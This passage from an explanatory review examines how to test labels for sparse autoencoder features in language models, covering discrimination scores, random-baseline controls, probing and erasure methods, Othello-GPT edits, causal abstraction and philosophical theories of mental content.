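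or 70 percent of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" does much worse than average, supplying 2.84 bits and leaving 101 candidates.

The experts knew that their labels left things out. Their notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages, and some describe features that predict "are" or "were". For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the notes included a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

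An ordinary detection score cannot reveal the problem, because it compares a label with one feature at a time. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$ with label $E$, it uses the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, a researcher draws pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model $J$ reads the label and estimates how likely each text is to activate $f$. The score is the share of pairs in which it ranks $t^+$ higher, averaged over the neighbours:

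$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big]$$

Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and its only neighbour, $g$, is active on plural nouns in biology. One pair of texts might be "the roots of both polynomials" and "the cells form tissues". With the label "plural nouns", the language model rates both texts about equally likely to activate $f$. It ranks the algebra text higher in two of four pairs, so the label scores 0.5, no better than chance. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it ranks all four pairs correctly and the score is 1.0, though both labels could have excellent detection scores.

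McCann estimates that the method, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. He did not run it on real features. He also suggests an alternative that takes little compute, dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This is a poor measure of whether the label is true, because a correct label would lose almost all of its score whenever many other features deserved the same one.

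The 82.1 percent figure can't be generalized to all features, because the most common labels in this set are nearly all about grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and features from such a narrow area are bound to share labels more often. But McCann counted only identical wording, which lowers the figure by treating "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels. He expects automatic labels to be shared even more often but has not measured this.

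Some sharing of labels is also harmless. A model may represent the same property at several layers and refine it along the way, as McCann acknowledges, and two features can have the same content. Sharing is a problem when the features respond to different texts or do different things. Anthropic, for example, found two "green" features, only one of which affected the answer about the colour of grass. If many such features share the label "plural noun", someone checking the claim that the model "uses its plural-noun feature" to choose a verb needs to know which feature is meant.

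### Whether random features would pass too

A label might pass these tests because of the method rather than because it fits the feature. A language model is good at finding themes, and a large dictionary gives it many chances to find one. Researchers have checked for this by replacing learned numbers with random ones and running the same tests.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In the first control, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained the rest. In the second, they let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from a random starting point. In the third, they fixed the activation weights, which determine when a feature is active, at random values and trained the directions and thresholds.

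The results below are for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing here means predicting a concept from the single best feature, and causal editing means changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Nearly random directions | Random activation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
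| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The control with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, measured by detection, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper's headline comparisons of controls with the trained SAE are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. As the table shows, the probing and editing figures come from different controls, and no single control scored best on every measure.

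In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known, random directions in 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of SAE to find them. In the more realistic of two settings, where some directions occurred much more often than others, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

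In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic interpretability as those from trained models. This is likely because an untrained network still passes along information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely running random controls.

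Heap's experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that the features reflect something the model learned, and Korznikov's shows that it is also not good evidence that SAE training found the model's own directions. Neither result shows that trained features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe theirs as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a judgment on SAEs.

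There are several reasons for caution about the near-ties:

- The trained SAEs were usually better. In 30 comparisons per measure, spread over two models, their lead was statistically significant 21 times for probing, 20 times for causal editing and every time for variance explained.
- The control that came closest was far from random. A direction that may turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to its starting point. For a random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions, a typical value is about 0.02. The activation weights, which determine what text a label has to describe, were also free to learn.
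- With random activation weights, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Even these read from a trained model, whose activations are full of information about the text, so some of them may respond to something real.
- The interpretability test used random inactive passages. It could not penalise over-broad labels in either group, and a harder test might separate the groups better.

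Coarse measures would produce ties even where real differences existed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard collection of SAE tests and concluded that two should not be used. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

All these results are averages over a dictionary, so for a single label they only provide a baseline score to beat. A detection score of 0.88 is little evidence for a label if features with nearly random directions average the same. The Golden Gate Bridge label has a different kind of support, because its feature responded to the bridge in Greek, in Korean and in photographs, and neither experiment suggests that an untrained network would connect those.

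### Features without a label

A low score may mean that the feature has no pattern, or that it has one that nobody managed to put into a phrase. Paulo and Belrose think the usual tests confuse these cases. The two researchers count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that do not, even if the person can't say how. The odd-one-out test measures this directly. People scored over 80 percent on a third of the 105 features, and below 30 percent on only one in seven.

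Language models can take the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, though people generally found the features somewhat more interpretable than the model did. Paulo and Belrose read this as a sign that the model was not finding convoluted patterns that people miss. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which uses a small language model to convert excerpts into lists of numbers and checks whether active excerpts lie closer to one another than to inactive ones. After they trained the small model for the task, this method's scores correlated about as well with the human ones (0.78). Ordinary detection scores, which depend on a written label, had a correlation of only 0.48, but fuzzing scores, which also depend on one, reached 0.77. Scores based on labels can therefore match human scores well, and the lower figure may be due more to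 the detection method than to how the labels are written.

The odd-one-out test shows that a feature's texts share a recognisable pattern, but not how broad that pattern is. The intruder is a text that activates some other feature, so it is usually about an unrelated subject. A reader can easily pick out a recipe from among four excerpts from legal documents, even if the feature responds to something much narrower than law.

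It also does not settle what the feature means, because someone may sort the texts correctly without knowing whether the feature stands for anger, insults or exclamation marks. This does not matter for some purposes, such as comparing two dictionaries. But anyone who wants to claim that a feature represents deception must be able to state its content, and that may take a much longer description than a default label. It is doubtful at present that even long descriptions would be enough. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose tried replacing a model's real feature activity with activity predicted from written descriptions, and the results were mostly negative.

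### A checklist of failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The label is too narrow | The feature is active, often weakly, on passages the label does not describe |
| The feature responds to a cue word | A few inserted words activate it in unrelated text, and paraphrases silence it |
| The label is too broad | The detection score drops when close negatives replace random ones, or text written from the label leaves the feature inactive |
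| The feature has gaps | It stays inactive on new texts that people cannot tell from its own examples |
| The label ignores strength | It predicts when the feature is active but not which passages activate it most |
| Many features fit the label | The discrimination score is close to 0.5 |
| The method finds themes anywhere | A randomised SAE or an untrained model scores about as well |
| There is a pattern but no good phrase for it | People find the odd one out, but every label scores badly |
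| There is no recognisable pattern | People find the odd one out no more than 20 percent of the time |

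## Testing whether the model uses what the label names

A label can fit a feature's activity perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the model's output. The tests so far compare the label with that activity, and activity shows only that the feature carries information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change something inside the model and check whether its output changes as they would expect from the label.

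### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turned each one into an experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets all three:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
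- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

A probe is enough to test for information. Suppose the property $Z$ is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The information that an activation $h$ carries about it is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss on new sentences cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number.

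To test for use, a researcher removes the information about the property, changes nothing else, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after reading "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should bring both close to 50 percent. If the edit produced 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the output might be worse, but the model would still favor the singular.

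It is difficult to make this edit without changing anything else. Suppose the probabilities move to 50–50, but the edit has also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. The researcher would then attribute the effect to number when it may come from the damage to that information. Harding therefore requires that every plausible probe for the property become less certain after the edit, while probes for all other properties give about the same predictions as before. Nobody can check every probe and every property, so experiments only approximate this standard, and she treats the support they give as a matter of degree.

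Her test for misrepresentation applies to the model's mistakes. Suppose BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can edit the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, that explanation gains support. The same test would apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks. If lowering that activity made the model's answers about those landmarks more accurate, that would be a reason to call the activity an error.

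*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, which makes claims based on them less general and so less explanatory. A feature shown to represent grammatical number when the model chooses verbs would need a new test for pronouns. The same paper drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has counterparts of Harding's first two conditions, adds coherence and uniformity for beliefs, and treats misrepresentation as redundant. All three accounts include the use condition, which matters most for feature labels.

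### Why erasing a property is weak evidence of use

A common way to remove a property is iterative null space projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced for removing protected attributes, such as gender, from activations. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property. The probe's weights form a direction $\mathbf{w}$, and the researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

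$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

That probe now predicts the property no better than chance. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes fail. If the model then does worse at its task, that may be because it was using the property.

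Harding objects that INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may still have access to the property in a nonlinear form. Harding also objects that the method doesn't protect other properties. In an invented two-dimensional example, "plural" lies along (1, 0), "subject of the sentence" lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The readout for "subject" is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Removing "plural" changes the activation to (0, 0.8) and lowers that readout to 0.64. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the cause could be the loss of "plural" or the weakening of "subject".

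Superposition makes directions overlap, so if it is common in language models, this problem is too. A drop in performance after INLP therefore doesn't show by itself whether the model was using the hypothesised property or a confounded one. Harding still thinks INLP gives coarse evidence about use, and one remedy she discusses is to run the experiment on inputs that have one property but not the other. She adds that in some cases it may be genuinely indeterminate which of the two the model represents.

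Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features other than the concept's, even when the concept's features are enough for a perfect probe. In their set-up, one part of the activation encodes the concept and another encodes the main task. If the two are correlated in the training examples closest to the probe's boundary, using both parts lets the probe separate those examples by a wider margin. Training favours the wider margin, so the probe's direction combines the two parts.

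In their example, a classifier predicts people's profession without using gender. A slanted gender probe causes INLP to mix the two, and the classifier's predictions then depend partly on gender. Its accuracy also falls, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that it had relied on gender from the start. With enough rounds of projection, INLP can destroy all the information in the activation.

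The obvious safeguard is to remove the same number of random directions and see whether that does less damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, did this with BERT, which predicted words with 94.1 percent accuracy before any edit. They compared INLP with two more economical methods. Mean projection removes one direction for each class, running from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. These are BERT's accuracies after they removed fine-grained parts of speech, which have 45 classes:

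| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions that were supposed to carry fine-grained parts of speech, so the large drop is not evidence that the model uses this information. The same happened for grammatical dependencies, but not for a coarser set of 12 parts of speech. The fine-grained set had passed this check in the original experiment, which removed fewer directions. With the other two methods, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions.

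These methods do much less unintended damage, but they do not separate correlated properties. If the plural nouns in the data are also more often subjects, the difference between the class averages points partly toward "subject", and the edit removes that part too.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In a more demanding test, researchers replace one value of a property with another and predict exactly how the output should change. The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Each move in Othello must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the enclosed discs change colour. The training data contained only sequences of moves such as "E3" and "D6", without the rules or a picture of the board.

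After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers left out every game with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised sequences. They then tested whether it kept track of the board:

1. They trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained model.
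2. They chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the altered board.
3. They worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

Editing one layer was not enough. In the example they show, the next layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. With these edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.68 without them. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), and the model cannot have memorised the legal moves for those boards.

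This comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. The probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, and the edits show that the model uses it. An edited model also predicts moves that are illegal on the real board, as expected if its activations misrepresent that board. Her worry about side effects still applies, because this kind of edit may also change other information. But random damage would be very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on another board.

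*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later revised the account of what the model represents. It trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached at most about 75 percent. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits, leaving 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. The paper also found parts of the model that drew only on every second move, which makes sense if the model keeps the two players' moves separate.

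Both sets of edits succeeded because, on any given turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from one player to the other. A successful edit therefore did not show which of the two interpretations was right. The case for "mine" and "yours" is that they can be read much more simply, because the same directions work whichever colour is about to move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly that a model's variables may not be the ones researchers expect.

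Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, so they suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, reached a similar conclusion about single neurons. In one layer, short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. To test the rules, they switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons contribute to the move the rules predict, but the model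 could usually still find it without them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, and these also learned the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*). Othello remains an unusually favourable case because the researchers knew every rule and could calculate the correct output for every edit. Nobody can specify the exact output that editing a feature labelled "deception" should produce.

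### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one property to a whole algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a network to carry out a computation. A researcher aligns each variable of the algorithm with something inside the network. If the alignment is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network must have matching effects.

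Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates each edit $i$ of the network into an edit of the algorithm. The core requirement is that for every such edit,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

The researcher must get the same values by editing the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's variables as by translating the edit first and then running the algorithm. Each variable of the algorithm must also have its own separate part of the network, though the researcher may first describe the network's values in new coordinates.

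An invented network that computes $(x+y)\times z$ shows how the test works. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = x+y+z, \qquad h_2 = x+y-z, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{h_1^2 - h_2^2}{4}$$

The hypothesis is that the network adds $x$ and $y$ to get a sum $S$, then multiplies $S$ by $z$. Neither hidden unit equals $S$, but a change of coordinates gives $S = (h_1+h_2)/2$ and $z = (h_1-h_2)/2$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units are 6 and 0, $S$ is 3, and the output is 9. For the input (4, 1, 2), the hidden units are 7 and 3, $S$ is 5, and the output is 10.

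Now we run the first input again, but swap in the value of $S$ from the second. The algorithm predicts 5 × 3 = 15. In the network, $S = 5$ and $z = 3$ give hidden units of 8 and 2, and the output is (64 − 4)/4 = 15, as predicted. Copying only $h_1$ would have given 12.25, which matches no step of the algorithm.

The test can also reject a hypothesis that gives the right answers. One such hypothesis is that the network computes $x\times z$ and $y\times z$ separately and then adds them. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical hidden units, although $x\times z$ is 3 for the first and 6 for the second. The swap therefore cannot be done, because the hidden layer does not contain $x\times z$.

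Matching an algorithm to a trained network often requires new coordinates too. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation ("same" or "different"). The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In an earlier experiment, Geiger's group could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they found a match once they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

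Harding pointed out a weakness in swapping activations between sentences. A researcher who takes an activation from a second sentence has to assume that the model represented that sentence correctly and that the two activations differ only in the property under test. Researchers can write toy sentences that differ in one word, but ordinary text rarely comes in such pairs.

Errors raise a different difficulty. Suppose a network matches the simple algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. A slightly different algorithm, with this exception built in, fits the network perfectly and contains no error. Geiger and colleagues observe that if we still want to say the network misrepresented the faces, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts more. So deciding whether a feature represents anything may already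 involve a preference for simplicity.

### What happens when any alignment map is allowed

The definition doesn't limit which new coordinates a researcher may use. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without a limit the test becomes trivial, because any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it, if the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information.

The arithmetic network shows how this can happen. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, $h_3 = x - y$, which has no effect on the output. We can now recover all three inputs from the hidden layer, so as long as $z$ is not zero, we can use $x\times z$, $y\times z$ and $z$ as new coordinates. If we take the first input again and replace its $x\times z$ with the second input's value, 8, the rejected algorithm predicts 8 + 6 = 14. Converting back to the original variables gives $x = 8/3$, $y = 2$ and $z = 3$,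 for which the network also outputs 14.

The rejected algorithm now passes, although the part of the network that produces the output has not changed. The map did the multiplication that the network would do if it implemented the algorithm. A map limited to weighted sums of the hidden units could not have done this, because $x\times z$ is not a weighted sum of them.

Sutter's group found such maps very hard to learn in practice, even when their theorem guaranteed that the maps existed. This offers experimenters some reassurance, but the theoretical objection remains. A match under an unrestricted map shows only that the required information is present and that someone could use it to control the network.

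Geiger and colleagues call even this "implementation" in a minimal sense, because the map allows complete control of the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that it is always a good explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and for that the map has to match how the system encodes things. If a child who can compare faces really compares "same" with "same", she should also be able to compare arrows, but an artificial map built to fit the faces gives us no reason to expect that.

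Researchers usually allow only linear maps, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction. This has worked well so far. According to Geiger and colleagues, experiments with linear maps have helped predict how a model handles unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. But small recurrent networks can store sequences in ways that no linear map captures, so allowing only linear maps could miss real variables. How complex a map or probe may be is partly a question about simplicity, and no single answer fits every network.

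### Defining a feature's meaning by what it does

Two papers from 2026 start from the feature's causal role instead of using it to check a label. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read this role from the weights, without sample texts. They compare $\mathbf{w}_i$, the SAE vector that determines when feature $i$ is active, with the model's vectors for input tokens to find which tokens activate the feature. They then compare the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the model's vectors for output tokens to find which tokens the feature promotes.

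They also compare $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the weights of the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A feature can affect which earlier tokens the model draws on, or how much later tokens draw on the current one, even if it isn't tied to any particular word. A label based on sample texts would miss this role.

In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly detected input tokens and late ones promoted output tokens.

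To check these predictions, they switched off 100 coherent features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For features of similar strength without a coherent group of tokens, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. This is good evidence for direct effects on the output, at least where a feature is strongest. It is weaker evidence about features that work mainly by activating other features, and it covers only one kind of meaning, a narrow group of related words.

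Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, define a feature's meaning by the causal chains that pass through it, from the prompt to the model's next words. They traced how Pythia-70M chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the men in the park". The chain runs through features for "plural noun", "plural subject" and "generate a plural verb". Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones.

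Features for "singular noun" were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model probably treats singular as the absence of plural. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia do not affect the verb. So the label "plural nouns", which human experts gave to 101 features in McCann's collection, may be accurate for all of them, but only some may help to choose the verb.

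Causal chains narrow down a feature's possible meanings more than sample texts do, because the feature must have the right effects as well as the right causes. An interpreter still has to put the chain into words. Solinsky and Pakhomov rely on what the prompts and outputs mean to an English speaker, and "more than one thing" and "takes a plural verb" could both describe much of the same chain. Which of these descriptions a causal role supports depends on one's general view of what determines content.

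### Whether interpretable features steer better

If good labels described what features do, dictionaries with better labels should be better for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. It measured interpretability with detection scores.

The steering test amplified 100 labelled features from each SAE while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the labelled concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made it 0.

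The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. If we ignore ties, this means the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with the most features active.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features were unsuitable for steering, so they selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.5 percent over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero, possibly because even a dictionary whose labels are poor on average contains some features that steer well.

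The study compares averages for whole dictionaries, so it cannot show that any particular label is wrong. It does show that a high interpretability score is a poor reason to expect a feature to steer well. It is also risky to infer from a low steering score that a label is wrong, because steering tests whether amplifying a feature makes the model write about the labelled concept. A "plural noun" feature could determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" in every sentence and still get a low steering score, since amplifying it would not make the model write about plural nouns.

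## Choosing between meanings that fit the same evidence

A feature can pass every test of fit and use and still have several possible meanings. The number features in Pythia, for example, could mean "more than one thing" or "takes a plural verb". Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using animals and people as examples, and have proposed competing theories of what gives an internal state its meaning. These theories assign different meanings to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so choosing a label sometimes requires choosing a theory.

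### The disjunction problem

Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. One night they see a fox in poor light, and the same state occurs. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that they have mistaken the fox for a dog. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox", and they have made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this puzzle its best-known form in 1984. It is called the disjunction problem because we can always turn an error into a correct response by adding another "or" to what the state means.

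Foxes are only one kind of unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists four. It discusses minds, but each case has a counterpart for the bridge feature:

- A fox in poor light resembles a passage about another San Francisco landmark, which activates the feature weakly.
- A drug or an electrode could produce the "dog" state directly, much as researchers set the feature's strength by hand when they steer.
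- The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" could make someone think of a dog. A question about which bridge leads north out of San Francisco might activate the feature without naming the bridge.
- The image of a dog on the retina lies on the causal path from the dog to the brain state. The tokens of a sentence lie on the path from the bridge to the feature.

The last case is harder for a language model than for a person because the causal path is longer. It runs from the bridge to the people who have seen it, to what they and others write, to the tokens, and through the earlier layers to the feature. Any point on this path could be what the feature represents.

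If the feature means whatever activates it, it means a long list of things, including similar bridges and other monuments, and its weak activity on them is never an error. Landau and Keren argue that this is a general problem for machine learning, because measuring what an activation correlates with cannot show which of those things it represents.

Philosophers have developed four kinds of theory that might narrow the list. They did not discuss the bridge feature, so applying their theories to it requires inference.

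### Information

The rings of a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, because trees usually grow one ring a year. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this kind of relation in 1981. In the theory's simplest form, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a successful probe is enough to establish content.

On this theory, the bridge feature represents too much, because it carries information about the phrase, the topic of the text and the presence of tourist attractions as well as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the original paper, adds that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge.

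The information the feature carries depends on where we set the threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in passages about the bridge, and strongly active on 50 of the 1,000, all in such passages. The probability that a passage is about the bridge is then 20 percent if we know only that the feature is active, and 100 percent if we know that it is strongly active.

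One way to repair the theory is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. Similarly, features are by default labelled from the passages that activate them most. Fodor objected that the content might then be "dog in good light" rather than "dog", and that even if the state means "dog" in good light, we need a reason to think it still means "dog" in bad light. The second objection also applies to default labels, because strong activity might mean the bridge while weak activity means something broader, such as San Francisco.

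Fodor's own solution was that a state means the cause on which its other causes depend. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it even if foxes stopped, so the state means "dog".

Fodor's theory gives an awkward result for the bridge feature. If everyone began to describe the bridge in completely new words, the bridge would no longer activate the feature, but the old sentences still would. The bridge's link to the feature thus depends on the text's link to it, and not the other way round, which suggests that the feature represents text. But no single kind of text is fundamental either, since the feature could stop responding to Greek and still respond to Korean and to photographs. Fodor's theory may then give the feature no content at all. The encyclopedia describes the same difficulty for dogs, which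 people can recognise by many different sights and sounds.

### Function

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* uses these responses to explain what the calls mean. On this account, a call is true when the monkeys face the kind of danger that the response would help them survive.

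Teleosemantics is the family of theories that base content on function in this way. A state represents what it is supposed to respond to, or what the systems that use it are supposed to deal with, and evolution or learning determines what that is. A state can therefore misrepresent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose neural state is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state represents flies, and it misrepresents when a bee causes it.

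In a language model, training takes the place of evolution, and the later layers are the feature's users. Training on text strengthens whatever improves next-token prediction. If that is why the bridge feature exists, its function may be to help later layers predict the words that usually occur in passages about the bridge. This favours "text about the bridge" over "the bridge" as the feature's meaning. Further training that rewards correct answers might change this conclusion.

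Whether the feature's weak activity is an error also depends on training. If texts about other San Francisco landmarks often go on to mention the bridge, some weak activity would improve predictions. Training might have preserved it for that reason, in which case it would be part of the feature's function rather than an error.

But selection does not always single out one meaning. Suppose rabbits evolve neurons that make them freeze when a dog is near. Neurons that responded to anything that looks like a dog would have protected them just as well. Some defenders of teleosemantics reply that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. A critic can answer that the dogs' being predators explains this better than their being dogs. Similarly, in a language model, a feature for the bridge and a feature for text about the bridge would have improved predictions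 equally.

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. This duplicate, Swampman, behaves just like the original but has no history of evolution or learning, so on the classical version of the theory none of his thoughts are about anything. Landau and Keren describe the reply of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback.

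People routinely make exact copies of AI models. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model that already works so well that fine-tuning, a later stage of training on chosen examples or human feedback, leaves its weights unchanged. If only fine-tuning on human feedback gives a model's states content about the world, the fine-tuned model has such content and the original does not, even though their weights are identical. Every downloaded copy would inherit this difference, which Søgaard finds absurd.

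A defender could reply that otherwise identical things often differ because of their history, as a perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote. But the two models would give the same outputs and react the same way to every edit. If the purpose of a label is to help predict what a model will do, a difference in content that depends only on history doesn't help.

### Structure

A map represents a coastline because the distances and directions on the paper match those on the ground. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to several models of route-planning, rats use these links to find the shortest way to a goal.

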